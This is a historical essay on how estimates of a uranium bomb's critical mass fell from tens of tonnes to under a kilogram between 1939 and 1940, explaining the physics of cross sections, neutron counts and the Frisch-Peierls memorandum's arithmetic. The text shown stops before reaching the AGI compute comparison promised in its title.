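# Critical mass estimates for a uranium bomb, from tons to kilograms, and what they imply for estimates of AGI's compute

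## What is a critical mass, and what must be known to estimate one?

A critical mass is the smallest amount of a material in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. It varies with the material's shape and surroundings, so physicists usually quote it for a bare sphere, the shape with the least surface for its volume. In the years just after the discovery of nuclear fission, whether a uranium bomb seemed practical depended largely on how big the critical mass was.

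Estimates of the critical mass changed greatly within a year. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published a figure of about 40 tonnes. This was the first numerical estimate, according to the physicist Cameron Reed in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*. Ten months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, estimated 0.6 kg in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. The value accepted today is 46 kg, which Mark Chadwick (2021) gives from modern nuclear data in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*.

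Perrin's estimate of 40 tonnes was for an oxide of natural uranium. The other two, 0.6 kg and 46 kg, are for one rare component of uranium in pure form. Much of the fall from 40 tonnes to 0.6 kg therefore came from the change of material. The later rise to 46 kg, a factor of 77, corrected a mistake about a single material. Perrin also seems to have given the quantity its name. Reed (2004), in *A reader Inquires*, found no use of "critical mass" in print earlier than Perrin's "masse critique".

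### Fission and the two isotopes

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium bombarded with neutrons yields barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Frisch and Lise Meitner explained the result. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split into two unequal pieces, a process soon known as fission. Each split releases about 200 million electron volts of energy, tens of millions of times what a carbon atom releases when it burns.

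Fission also releases neutrons. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, physicist Henry Smyth's 1945 account of the bomb project for the American public, explains why. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than lighter ones, so when a heavy nucleus splits, its fragments have too many neutrons to be stable. If a uranium-238 nucleus split exactly in half, each half would be a palladium nucleus with nine more neutrons than the heaviest stable palladium. Most of this surplus disappears through radioactive decay, which turns neutrons into protons, but a few neutrons fly out and may split other nuclei. If enough of them do, a chain reaction follows.

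Uranium has several isotopes, which have the same chemistry but different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234. Uranium-235, the isotope that matters most for a bomb, is thus only about one atom in 140.

What a neutron does in uranium depends on its speed. Neutrons leave a fission fast, with an average energy of about two million electron volts. Collisions with light atoms such as hydrogen or carbon slow them more than collisions with heavy atoms do, and a material added to slow them is called a moderator. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 very readily but do not split uranium-238. Fast neutrons can split either isotope, but they split uranium-238 only above a threshold of about one million electron volts, and collisions in a block of uranium-238 soon slow them below it. They then pass through a range of intermediate speeds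 at which uranium-238 tends to capture them without splitting.

For that reason a lump of ordinary uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction, however large it is. To make one possible, one can either remove the uranium-238 or mix the uranium with a moderator, which slows most neutrons below the speeds at which uranium-238 readily absorbs them. A reactor can use slow neutrons, but a bomb needs fast ones because the reaction has to build up before the heat blows the material apart. The relevant mass for a bomb is therefore the critical mass of uranium-235 with fast neutrons.

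### Cross section and mean free path

Physicists express the chance of a nuclear event as an area. Smyth compared this to firing a bullet at a sheet studded with steel discs, where the chance of a hit is the share of the sheet that the discs cover. The cross section is the area an imaginary disc would need to produce the observed rate of hits. It can differ from the actual area of the nucleus, although that is a sensible first guess. A nucleus is roughly 10^-12 cm across, which gives an area of the order of 10^-24 square centimetres. Two physicists at Purdue University named that unit the barn in December 1942, because by nuclear standards it was as big as a barn. Papers from 1939 and 1940 predate the name and give cross sections in square centimetres.

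A nucleus has a separate cross section for each thing that can happen to the neutron. The US Department of Energy's *Cross Section* distinguishes fission, scattering (the neutron bounces off) and capture (the nucleus absorbs it and stays whole), all of which vary with the neutron's speed. The fission cross section of uranium-235 is about 587 barns for slow neutrons and about 1.2 for fast ones. Because a bomb relies on fast neutrons, a physicist who knew only the slow value, however precisely, would have known very little about a bomb.

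The mean free path is the average distance a neutron travels before it collides with a nucleus, and it can be calculated from the cross section. If a cubic centimetre holds n nuclei and each presents a target of area σ, the mean free path is 1/(nσ), so larger targets and more closely packed nuclei both shorten it. A mean free path can also be calculated for a single kind of event, such as fission. Chadwick puts the average distance a fast neutron travels in uranium-235 metal before causing a fission at 17 cm, and the average distance between collisions of any kind that appreciably change its course at 4 cm.

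### Why there is a critical size

The second chapter of Smyth's report, *Statement Of The Problem*, lists four things that can happen to a neutron in uranium. It can escape through the surface, be captured by uranium without causing fission, be captured by an impurity, or cause a fission. The chain reaction continues if fission produces at least as many neutrons as these four processes use up.

The Smyth Report gives an example that starts with 100 free neutrons. If the fissions they cause produce 105 new neutrons, the multiplication factor is 1.05 and the reaction grows. If they produce 99, the reaction dies away. After a hundred rounds, a factor of 1.05 makes the neutron population about 130 times larger, while a factor of 0.99 shrinks it to little more than a third of its original size. The material is critical when the factor is exactly one. If each fission releases 2.5 neutrons, this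 happens when two in every five neutrons cause another fission and the other three are lost.

Fission produces neutrons throughout a sphere's volume, but they escape only through its surface. Doubling the radius multiplies the surface area by four and the volume by eight, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. A small sphere loses too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. As the radius increases, the share lost falls until production and loss balance. The mass of the sphere at that radius is the critical mass.

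Making the sphere bigger reduces only the fraction of neutrons that escape. Capture by uranium-238 or by impurities happens throughout the volume, just as fission does, so the ratio of captures to fissions stays the same at any size. If capture alone removes too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, as it does in plain natural uranium, no critical mass exists. Physicists therefore had to establish whether the reaction was possible before they could estimate how much material it needed, and in 1939 they were not sure of either.

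### How the mass depends on the cross section

The simplest case is a pure material in which every collision causes a fission, with no scattering or capture. The only length that matters is then the neutrons' mean free path. A sphere much smaller than the mean free path loses nearly all its neutrons, and a sphere many times larger loses few, so the critical radius must be a fixed multiple of it. Frisch and Peierls reasoned this way. The multiple depends on how many neutrons each fission releases, not on the density or cross section.

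The rest is arithmetic. Write R for the critical radius, M for the critical mass, ρ for the density and σ for the cross section. The number of nuclei per cubic centimetre is proportional to the density, so R is proportional to 1/(ρσ), and the mass of a sphere is proportional to its density times the cube of its radius:

M ∝ ρR³ ∝ ρ × 1/(ρσ)³ = 1/(ρ²σ³)

An error in the cross section produces a much larger error in the critical mass, because mass grows as the cube of the radius. If a physicist uses a cross section ten times too large, the mean free path and the critical radius will each be ten times too small, and the mass will be a thousand times too small. An error of a factor of two in the cross section becomes a factor of eight in the mass. Density matters less, and physicists knew it better, but the critical mass still depends on its square.

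This is broadly how the 1940 figure went wrong. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, traces the underestimate to a conjectured fast-neutron cross section of 10 barns, where the modern value is about 1.2. Under the cube rule, correcting the cross section alone raises the estimate from 0.6 kg to about 350 kg. Uranium metal is also denser than the memorandum assumed, about 19 grams per cubic centimetre rather than 15, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to roughly 220 kg, still well above the true figure of 46 kg.

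Most of the remaining gap comes from scattering, which the memorandum ignored. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) counts this omission and the inflated fission cross section as the memorandum's two physically wrong assumptions. Scattering helps the chain reaction by keeping neutrons in the metal longer, which gives them more chances to cause a fission. A fast neutron changes course about every 4 cm and travels 17 cm on average before it causes a fission, while the critical sphere of uranium-235 has a radius of 8.8 cm. If neutrons flew straight, one starting at the centre would have only about a 40% chance of causing a fission before it reached the surface, and one starting anywhere else would on average have a lower chance.

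Scattering also makes the mass less sensitive to the fission cross section. In the elementary theory of wandering neutrons, as Chadwick sets it out, the critical radius is proportional to the square root of the product of the two paths, and an error in the fission cross section alone changes only one of them. Doubling that cross section, with the other path unchanged, cuts the mass by a factor of about 2.8, compared with 8 under the cube rule. The elementary theory somewhat understates the sensitivity because it is accurate only for spheres much larger than the paths involved, and the correction that wartime physicists added restores part of it. The real dependence lies between the elementary result and the cube rule, and is still steep enough that a modest measurement error causes a large error in the estimated mass.

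### What nobody had measured well in 1939

Peierls worked out a formula for the critical size in a paper he submitted in June 1939. Reed, in *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, regards the paper as the first detailed analysis of the physics. Peierls put no numbers into the formula because, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, physicists knew the cross sections and the number of neutrons per fission only roughly.

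The most serious unknown was the fission cross section of uranium-235 for fast neutrons. At first, nobody had a separated sample to test. Experimenters used natural uranium, in which fissions of uranium-238 far outnumber those of uranium-235 when the neutrons have more than about one million electron volts of energy. They therefore had to infer the uranium-235 value from measurements with slower neutrons. Early in 1940, John Dunning at Columbia University studied a sample of separated uranium-235 and showed that it was the isotope slow neutrons split, but he did not determine its cross section for fast neutrons.

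The number of neutrons per fission was known better, but still not well. Hans von Halban's group in Paris had found 3.5, give or take 0.7. At Columbia, Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi had found 2.2, and Walter Zinn and Leo Szilard 2.3. Louis Turner at Princeton gave 3.05. At 3.5 neutrons per fission, a sphere is critical when 29 of every hundred neutrons cause another fission, and at 2.2 it takes 45. As late as June 1940, according to the Smyth Report, it was generally known only that the number lay between one and three, and at one there is no chain reaction.

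Scattering posed a subtler problem. Experimenters could measure how strongly a piece of natural uranium weakened a beam of neutrons, which gave them the total cross section for all kinds of collision combined. Estimating the critical size also requires knowing the angles at which neutrons scatter, because a neutron that is barely deflected continues towards the surface almost as if it had not collided.

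An estimate for natural uranium also required knowing how strongly uranium-238 captures neutrons at each speed, how the moderator behaves, and how impurities affect the reaction, since some could stop it at a few parts per million. There was hardly any uranium metal to work with. By 1940 the United States had produced no more than a few grams, of doubtful purity. A standard handbook of 1943 listed the metal's melting point only as below 1,850 °C, although it is about 1,150 °C.

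With inputs like these, competent people could disagree widely without making mathematical errors. In the summer of 1940, the usual guess for the critical size of a uranium-235 bomb was between one and one hundred kilograms, according to Smyth's *Statement Of The Problem*. By the cube rule, an uncertainty of less than a factor of five in one cross section can produce that range.

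## Why did physicists in 1939 expect a bomb to need tons of uranium or a whole country's industry?

This expectation came from two separate beliefs about different materials. One was that a bomb of ordinary uranium would weigh tons. The other was that collecting enough uranium-235 for a bomb would take the industry of a whole country. Ordinary uranium was easy to buy in 1939, but no quantity of it can explode. A 46 kg sphere of pure uranium-235 can sustain the reaction a bomb needs, but in 1939 nobody had separated a visible amount of the isotope.

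The published estimates of tons were for natural uranium, and nobody had shown that a bomb of pure uranium-235 needed tons. Together, the beliefs that a bomb needs tons of uranium and that it has to be made of the rare isotope seem to rule out a practical bomb. Forty tonnes of pure uranium-235 would use up all the uranium-235 in about 5,600 tonnes of natural uranium, even if the separation wasted none.

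### Perrin's forty tonnes

In early March 1939, Frédéric Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski found in Paris that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. They then tried to work out how many neutrons each fission releases, but struggled to calculate the number from their measurements. They needed a theorist, and Delime (2022), in a French doctoral thesis, recounts how Joliot brought in Francis Perrin, who had doctorates in both mathematics and physics and who saw all the group's documents from March. On 22 April the three experimenters published their figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission.

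In April, Perrin estimated the critical mass at more than 15 tonnes of uranium oxide. In a note published on 1 May, he gave 40 tonnes, or 12 tonnes if a surrounding layer sent some of the escaping neutrons back. The 12-tonne sphere would be only a third smaller in diameter than the 40-tonne one.

How much weight the 40 tonnes can bear depends on one assumption, which is easiest to see in the standard theory of neutrons diffusing through a material. Let k be the multiplication factor in a body so large that no neutrons escape. Let L be a length that measures how far a neutron wanders before a nucleus absorbs it. The critical radius is then roughly

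R = πL / √(k − 1)

and the critical mass is proportional to 1/(k − 1)^(3/2). If k falls from 1.2 to 1.05, the mass rises eightfold. At k = 1 the radius is infinite, and below 1 the equation has no solution. Anyone who arrives at 40 tonnes, or at any finite mass, has already taken k to be greater than one.

In April 1939 nobody had measured k for uranium oxide. Perrin's inputs probably came largely from the group he was helping, whose count of 3.5 neutrons per fission was about one too high (the modern value is close to 2.5). Even a correct count would not have been enough to determine k, because uranium nuclei absorb many neutrons without splitting. According to *Balance of Emission and Absorption of Neutrons by Uranium*, Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found only about 1.5 fast neutrons for each slow neutron that uranium absorbed. That leaves a much smaller surplus of neutrons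 than the 3.5 figure suggests, and it applies only to neutrons that have already slowed down.

It is somewhat unclear whether Perrin's figure of 40 tonnes was for slow or fast neutrons, and only the fast case matters for a bomb. Reed described it in 2004 as an estimate for neutrons slowed by a moderator, but in a conference talk on Perrin's paper Reed calls it a fast-neutron critical mass.

The figure did not discourage the French, who mainly wanted to produce power. They had considered a bomb too, and on 4 May the group filed the last of its three patents, on explosive charges. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo, had several tens of tonnes of oxide left over from making radium. On 13 May, according to Delime, Joliot and the company drew up an agreement for five tonnes for a first trial and fifty more if it worked. Over the summer the experimenters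 filled copper spheres, first 30 cm and then 50 cm across, with moist oxide and measured the neutrons inside. They saw that fissions caused further fissions, but the chains died out.

### Why natural uranium has no critical mass

No sphere of dry oxide of any size would have done better, because uranium-238 captures neutrons. A rough neutron count shows how badly this spoils the reaction.

Neutrons have an average energy of two million electron volts when released. At that energy, Chadwick gives the fission cross section of uranium-238 as 0.54 barns. But a neutron is several times more likely to set a uranium-238 nucleus vibrating, and lose much of its energy, than to split it. The fission cross section falls to 0.014 barns at one million electron volts and 0.001 barns at 0.6 million.

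Natural uranium contains about one atom of uranium-235 for every 139 of uranium-238. For a neutron that has slowed to 0.6 million electron volts, the uranium-235 atom has a fission cross section of about 1.2 barns. The 139 uranium-238 atoms together add 0.14 barns for fission, but each also has a capture cross section of roughly 0.1 barns, or some 14 barns in all. So fewer than one in ten of the neutrons absorbed at this energy cause a fission. At 2.5 neutrons per fission, each absorbed neutron yields about 0.2 new ones. Fissions that occur before the neutrons have slowed raise the total, but do not bring it near one.

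Increasing the mass does not change k, so only a change in composition helps. Dry uranium with less than 6.6% uranium-235 cannot go critical even in large quantities, according to a guide to criticality accidents from the French atomic energy commission (CEA, 2001). Natural uranium has about a ninth of that share. Perrin's 40 tonnes of oxide would have contained some 240 kg of uranium-235, about five critical masses of the pure isotope, but the uranium-238 mixed in with it would have kept it from going critical.

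With a moderator, natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction, but only a slow one, and ordinary water doesn't work as the moderator. At Columbia, Fermi, Herbert Anderson and Leo Szilard measured more neutrons coming out of uranium in water than the uranium absorbed, and they were inclined to conclude that a chain reaction would follow. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that the physicist George Placzek talked them out of it. Water absorbs neutrons too, so they would have to use less of it. With less water, the neutrons slow down less quickly, and uranium captures more of them before they have slowed. Szilard gave up on water and turned to graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons.

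Tons of uranium were a sensible figure for that project because it was a reactor, not a bomb. In October 1939, Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, proposed embedding 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide in about 100 tons of graphite, in a pile four metres on a side. He added that nobody could yet forecast with any assurance whether it would work.

### The bomb on a boat

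Figures in tonnes also appeared in discussions that had little to do with critical size. In the summer of 1939, the Berlin physicist Siegfried Flügge published an article on whether nuclear energy could be put to practical use. He calculated that a cubic metre of uranium oxide, a little over four tonnes, holds enough energy to lift a cubic kilometre of water 27 km into the air. At 200 million electron volts per fission, his figure is correct to within about 10%. But it measures the energy released if every uranium nucleus splits, and doesn't show how little uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Reed notes that Flügge did not use the term critical mass.

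The best-known suggestion that a uranium bomb might be very heavy is in a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted by Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein on 2 August 1939. In the text printed by the Nuclear Museum, Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in "a large mass of uranium" now seemed almost certain in the near future, and that bombs were "conceivable" but "much less certain". He thought one bomb, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the whole port and some of the surrounding area, but that such bombs might well prove too heavy for aircraft.

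Einstein gave no weight and no calculation. He expected the bomb to need a boat because he assumed a large mass of uranium, and that assumption came from the slow-neutron reaction in natural uranium that Szilard was then trying to achieve. Szilard knew that this was a weak basis for predicting a bomb. In the memorandum he attached to the letter, he explained that research so far had dealt only with slow neutrons, that it was an open question whether a chain reaction would also run on fast ones, and that if it did, very dangerous bombs would be easy to make. Szilard's *Memorandum* (1939), dated 23 April, had already proposed simple experiments to settle this. He had identified the right question, but his practical work was on ordinary uranium and graphite.

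Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, which met on 21 October. According to Szilard, the army's representative told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Eugene Wigner replied that in that case perhaps the army's budget could be cut. The committee promised $6,000, mostly for graphite, but the money did not arrive until the following spring.

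### Bohr and the rare isotope

The belief that a bomb would take a country's industry began with nuclear theory. Niels Bohr landed in New York on 16 January 1939, just after learning of fission, according to a timeline by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Within weeks, he attributed the fission caused by slow neutrons to uranium's rare isotope alone.

The argument depends on whether a nucleus has an odd or an even number of neutrons, because neutrons bind more tightly in pairs. Uranium-235 has 143, so an incoming neutron completes a pair and releases about 6.5 million electron volts. Uranium-238 has 146, all already paired, so one more releases only about 4.8 million. Either nucleus needs roughly six million electron volts to stretch it to the point where electrical repulsion pushes it apart. Capturing even a slow neutron therefore gives uranium-235 enough energy to split. Uranium-238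 falls more than a million electron volts short, and only a fast neutron can supply the rest. Bohr set out this reasoning in a passage cited by a letter in the review Inference, though the figures here are modern.

According to the same letter, Bohr concluded with relief that nobody could produce nuclear weapons. In *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age*, a popular retelling with reconstructed dialogue, Shifman (2020) has him give two reasons. The neutrons from fission could not keep a reaction going in natural uranium, and there was too little of the uranium-235 that they could split. The first reason is correct and will remain so. But separation can overcome the scarcity of uranium-235 in ore, so the feasibility of a bomb depended on how much separation would cost.

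Bohr's famous remark about the effort separation would take is poorly sourced. SHiPS's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*, a teaching resource, places it in early 1939 and has Bohr saying that it could never happen "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". Those words come from Richard Rhodes's 1986 history. The letter in Inference gives only a paraphrase, that separation would take the resources of an entire country, and calls it something Bohr "later remarked". The two versions agree in substance, but it is unclear whether Bohr said this in 1939 or said afterwards that he had thought so, and the exact wording deserves little trust. Whether he was right depends on what the wartime plants cost.

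Neither version of the remark includes a quantity. The size of the factory depends on how many kilograms it has to produce, and nobody had an estimate for uranium-235. A plant to make ten tonnes would need 10,000 times the output of a plant to make one kilogram. Bohr may have had a rough mass in mind, but he was more likely reacting to the difficulty of separating any uranium-235 at all. The two isotopes have the same chemistry and differ in mass by little more than 1%. A year later, Frisch and Peierls described the separation methods as recent and slow, and noted that nobody had yet applied them to uranium.

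For a year, Bohr's claim that uranium-235 was responsible for fission by slow neutrons was also only a theory, based on an argument about paired neutrons. Dunning's group, working with Alfred Nier of the University of Minnesota, had confirmed it by March 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Until then, anyone planning an industry around the rare isotope would have had to rely on Bohr's argument.

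### What the British government heard

Both beliefs reached ministers in Britain, where they merged. In April 1939 two Nobel laureates, George Thomson and Lawrence Bragg, wanted the government to secure uranium ore before Germany could. The question went to Henry Tizard, chair of the committee on the science of air warfare, who put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to one. Officials still made enquiries, found that Union Minière owned the Congo uranium and had friendly managers, and saw no need to buy it at once. Tizard's committee continued to support research, and Thomson in London and Mark Oliphant in Birmingham ran experiments.

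On 5 August 1939, three days after the date on Einstein's letter, Winston Churchill wrote to the air minister, Kingsley Wood. Churchill, then out of office, feared that Hitler might use rumours of a uranium explosive to frighten Britain into giving way over Poland, and he wanted the government ready to call the bluff. His scientific advice came from Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who was his chief scientific adviser during the war (Ruane, 2022).

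Churchill gave four reasons not to be alarmed. First, only a minor constituent of uranium was effective, and extracting it would take many years. Second, the chain process needed a large mass of uranium, which would blow itself apart with a mild detonation before anything violent could develop. Third, the Germans could not do the necessary experiments on a small scale, so they could not keep them secret. Fourth, Germany controlled only a little uranium, in what had been Czechoslovakia.

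The letter's point about extraction is Bohr's, and it applies to a bomb made of uranium-235. The mild detonation is what physicists would expect from slow neutrons in a large moderated mass. No single bomb would have both problems, because once the uranium-235 has been extracted, the reaction can run on fast neutrons, and the reasons for expecting a large mass and a weak explosion no longer hold. Each statement had respectable physics behind it, but a minister reading the letter could not have known that they described two different bombs. The letter was still right as a forecast for the next few months, which was what Churchill needed.

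By February 1940 Thomson's team had failed to get a chain reaction in natural uranium, which seemed to confirm the scepticism, and Thomson decided that the work was not worth pursuing. His experiments tested whether natural uranium could work in a reactor or a bomb, but not whether the pure isotope could.

### Why almost nobody calculated the pure isotope

By the autumn of 1939, Bohr had identified uranium-235 in print as the isotope that slow neutrons split, and Rudolf Peierls had published a general formula for critical size. Yet Frisch and Peierls opened their memorandum of March 1940 (reproduced by Shifman) by pointing to "a possibility which seems to have been overlooked in these earlier discussions".

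Peierls himself had apparently overlooked the possibility of a bomb made of pure uranium-235. Chadwick writes that Peierls realised in 1939 that a fast chain reaction was possible in uranium-235, but Reed, who has analysed the 1939 paper in detail, concludes that he did not consider a bomb of the pure isotope until Frisch raised it with him in early 1940. Reed's account better fits the memorandum's opening, and it also fits Peierls's belief at the time that the critical mass of uranium was of the order of tons.

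Part of the explanation is that the Paris group and, in practice, Szilard were looking for a source of power. For Szilard, a working reactor was the next step he could take. Natural uranium was attractive for power because it needed no isotope separation. Even in June 1940, *Memorandum concerning the possible usefulness of the separation of uranium isotopes* (Szilard, 1940) argued for separation as a backup for a power plant, because natural uranium might turn out not to sustain a chain reaction.

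Bohr's argument may also have discouraged physicists from considering a uranium-235 bomb. It explained why slow neutrons split uranium-235, so the isotope became known for slow-neutron fission, which was useless for a bomb. The same theory implies that fast neutrons split it too, because slow neutrons already supply enough energy and extra energy does not prevent fission. Physicists could easily have drawn that conclusion, but it had no practical use while uranium-235 was available only as 0.7% of natural uranium.

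Temperament also affected what physicists expected. *The Intellectual Migration* includes Szilard's story of asking Fermi, early in 1939, about the chance of a chain reaction. Fermi called it a remote possibility, and when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi that meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and take precautions. Most physicists were closer to Fermi. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, let alone in a separated isotope, which nobody had.

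A physicist who calculated the critical mass of pure uranium-235 in the autumn of 1939 might well not have seen how small a bomb could be. The best published evidence was a measurement by Merle Tuve, of the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which appeared that September in Bohr and John Wheeler's long paper on fission. Tuve had used natural uranium and neutrons of 0.6 million electron volts, below the threshold of uranium-238, so the fissions he saw came mostly from uranium-235. Chadwick shows that Tuve's result implies a cross section of about 0.4 barns for the pure isotope, a third of the true value. With that cross section, the simple method that Frisch and Peierls later used, which assumes that neutrons fly straight until they cause a fission, gives a critical mass of about nine tonnes. The better formula that Los Alamos used in 1943, which allows for scattering, gives about 600 kg.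 A careful physicist using the best published measurement and the simplest method would therefore have found that the pure isotope also needed tons, and would have had good reason to agree with Bohr.

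## How did Frisch and Peierls reach a figure of about one pound in 1940?

Frisch and Peierls put four numbers into a formula that Peierls had published the year before. Their values for the neutrons released per fission and the density of the metal were roughly right. The other two, a fission cross section of 10 barns and a scattering cross section of zero, were guesses about an isotope that nobody had yet tested with fast neutrons, and both were badly wrong. With correct inputs, the formula would have given a critical mass within about 50% of the true one.

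### Peierls's formula

Perrin's paper implied that a piece of uranium just under the critical size is harmless while one just over it has a runaway chain reaction, and Peierls began his work because he found so sharp a change hard to believe. In a 1979 interview, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview*, he said he had blamed Perrin's rough approximations and set out to do better. His own mathematics gave the same sharp change, and he admitted that he could have seen this right away.

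The Cambridge Philosophical Society received his paper on 14 June 1939 and published it in October. As Reed sets it out, Peierls described a material by a single number, ξ, which runs from zero to one:

ξ² = (ν − 1)σf / (νσf + σs)

Here ν is the number of neutrons per fission, and σf and σs are the cross sections for fission and scattering. The numerator measures the net gain in neutrons from fission, and the denominator measures all the neutrons that come out of collisions, whether released by fission or scattered. The value of ξ is near zero for a material that barely multiplies neutrons and near one for a material that multiplies them very strongly.

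Peierls could solve the problem at the two ends of this scale. Near zero, the critical sphere is many mean free paths across, and neutrons diffuse through it like a gas. Near one, the sphere is small and most neutrons cross it in a single flight. Uranium-235 falls in between, at about 0.51 on modern data. Reed put modern cross sections into both of Peierls's solutions and compared the results with the theory that Los Alamos used later, which gives about 45 kg. The radii from Peierls's solutions correspond to masses of about 38 kg and 67 kg. The average of the two radii is within 5% of the radius from the later theory.

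The formula ignores neutrons that a nucleus captures without splitting, so it describes pure uranium-235 well but natural uranium poorly. Peierls was apparently not yet considering pure uranium-235.

He also hesitated over publishing, because the topic was dangerous. By his account, Frisch reassured him that a paper on the mathematics could do no harm, because Bohr and Wheeler's paper on fission had shown that a fast chain reaction in ordinary uranium would not work. The dates don't quite fit, since Bohr and Wheeler published on 1 September, eleven weeks after Peierls had submitted his manuscript. Peierls may have been remembering the proof stage, when he could still have withdrawn the paper and when, according to Mark Chadwick, he added a note about Bohr and Wheeler's theory. From October 1939, anyone with a university library could read the formula.

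### Frisch's question

Frisch had worked at Bohr's institute in Copenhagen before coming to Birmingham in the summer of 1939, and he knew Bohr's argument that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. The British authorities classed both him and Peierls as enemy aliens, but the two could still do nuclear physics because, as Mark Chadwick notes, officials considered it less sensitive than radar.

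Around February 1940, according to an article for the American Nuclear Society, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if one had a large sample of pure uranium-235. Peierls recalled that this seemed like science fiction. Physicists who separated isotopes were proud to produce micrograms or milligrams, and they had mostly worked with elements easier to handle than uranium. But Peierls already had a formula that needed only a few numbers. He and Frisch would have guessed that the answer was in tons, and the result amazed them.

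### The arithmetic

Frisch and Peierls wrote up the idea in two parts, a three-page summary that an official could follow and a seven-page technical appendix. They estimated the critical size in one paragraph of the appendix. They assumed that scattering was negligible and that each fission releases 2.3 neutrons, the most probable value from what they called two independent determinations. These were presumably the Columbia measurements of 2.2 and 2.3.

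With no scattering, σs is zero and the fission cross section cancels out of Peierls's formula, leaving ξ² = (ν − 1)/ν. For 2.3 neutrons per fission, ξ² is 1.3/2.3, or 0.57. The critical radius is therefore a fixed multiple of the mean free path for a given ν. Frisch and Peierls gave the multiple as 0.8.

They did not show how they got the 0.8, and historians have since tried to work it out. Reed (2022), in *Comments on the Physics of the Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, discusses its origin, and *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* derives the factor by putting the memorandum's assumptions directly into Peierls's approximate solution. A rough check is also possible without Peierls's mathematics. At 2.3 neutrons per fission, the sphere is critical when one neutron in 2.3, or 43%, causes another fission. If the radius is 0.8 of a mean free path, a neutron that starts at the centre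 has a 55% chance of hitting a nucleus before it reaches the surface (1 − e^−0.8). A neutron that starts further out usually has a lower chance, and the average over the whole sphere is 41%. Since more fissions happen near the centre than near the surface, the real average is a little higher, close to the 43% required. So 0.8 is the right factor for a material that does not scatter neutrons.

The next step is the mean free path. Frisch and Peierls took a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre and a fission cross section of 10^-23 square centimetres, which is 10 barns. A cubic centimetre then holds

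n = 15 × (6.02 × 10^23) / 235 = 3.8 × 10^22 nuclei

and the mean free path is

L = 1/(nσ) = 1 / (3.8 × 10^22 × 10^-23) = 2.6 cm.

The critical radius is 0.8 × 2.6 cm, or 2.1 cm, which makes the sphere about the size of a golf ball. Its volume is 4π/3 × 2.1³, or 38.8 cubic centimetres. At 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the sphere weighs 582 grams, which Frisch and Peierls rounded to 600.

That is 1.3 pounds. Frisch and Peierls called it "about one pound" in the summary, the part officials were most likely to read. Reed found that they wrote of a critical size, amount or radius. Neither part contains the phrase "critical mass".

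The choice of formula made little difference. Mark Chadwick put the same inputs into the formula that Los Alamos adopted in 1943 and got 0.44 kg. The neutron count mattered more. The Paris group's figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission would have given a critical mass of about 110 grams, but Frisch and Peierls used a more accurate one. Their small errors in the neutron count and the density both made the mass too large, so neither explains the underestimate.

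### What was new, and what was a guess

Frisch and Peierls's main novelty was to ask about pure uranium-235. Removing the uranium-238 removes the obstacle that had made physicists doubt a fast chain reaction. In pure uranium-235, nearly every neutron that doesn't escape splits another nucleus, so a sphere of some size must be critical, whatever the cross section is. Their cross section of 10 barns affected only how large that sphere had to be.

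Frisch and Peierls also explained why the neutrons had to be fast, a point on which Szilard had been waiting for experiments. In a mixture of uranium and a hydrogen-bearing moderator, about a ten-thousandth of a second passes between one fission and the next, which is slow enough to limit the energy released to about that of an ordinary explosive. In the pure metal, they put the interval at 2.6 billionths of a second, nearly 40,000 times shorter. Correcting the cross section would make that interval several times longer, but it would still be far shorter than in the mixture, so the argument holds.

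Their third claim was that the cost of separation was "certainly not prohibitive", though they admitted that they knew too little about large chemical plants to estimate it. In the interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Peierls recalled that they decided the bomb would be worth it even if the plant cost as much as a battleship. The claim about cost, unlike the other two, depended heavily on the one-pound estimate. About 85 kg of natural uranium contains 600 grams of uranium-235, but getting 46 kg requires processing at least 6.5 tonnes.

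In their summary, Frisch and Peierls called the critical size the only uncertainty in their conclusions. They were "fairly confident" that it was roughly a pound, but said that this rested on theoretical ideas nobody had positively confirmed. They added that a much larger critical size would make the bomb harder to build, and that a small amount of separated uranium would settle the question. They were unusually candid and identified the right unknown, but they gave no range, and a reader with no physics could hardly have guessed that "roughly a pound or so" left room for a hundred pounds. By the cube rule, reducing the cross section from 10 barns to 5 would alone raise the figure to nearly 5 kg.

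### Where the ten barns came from

Frisch and Peierls acknowledged that nobody had tested how uranium-235 behaves with fast neutrons. They concluded from what they called rather simple theoretical arguments that almost every collision produces fission. This is why they left out scattering, but it doesn't account for the number 10.

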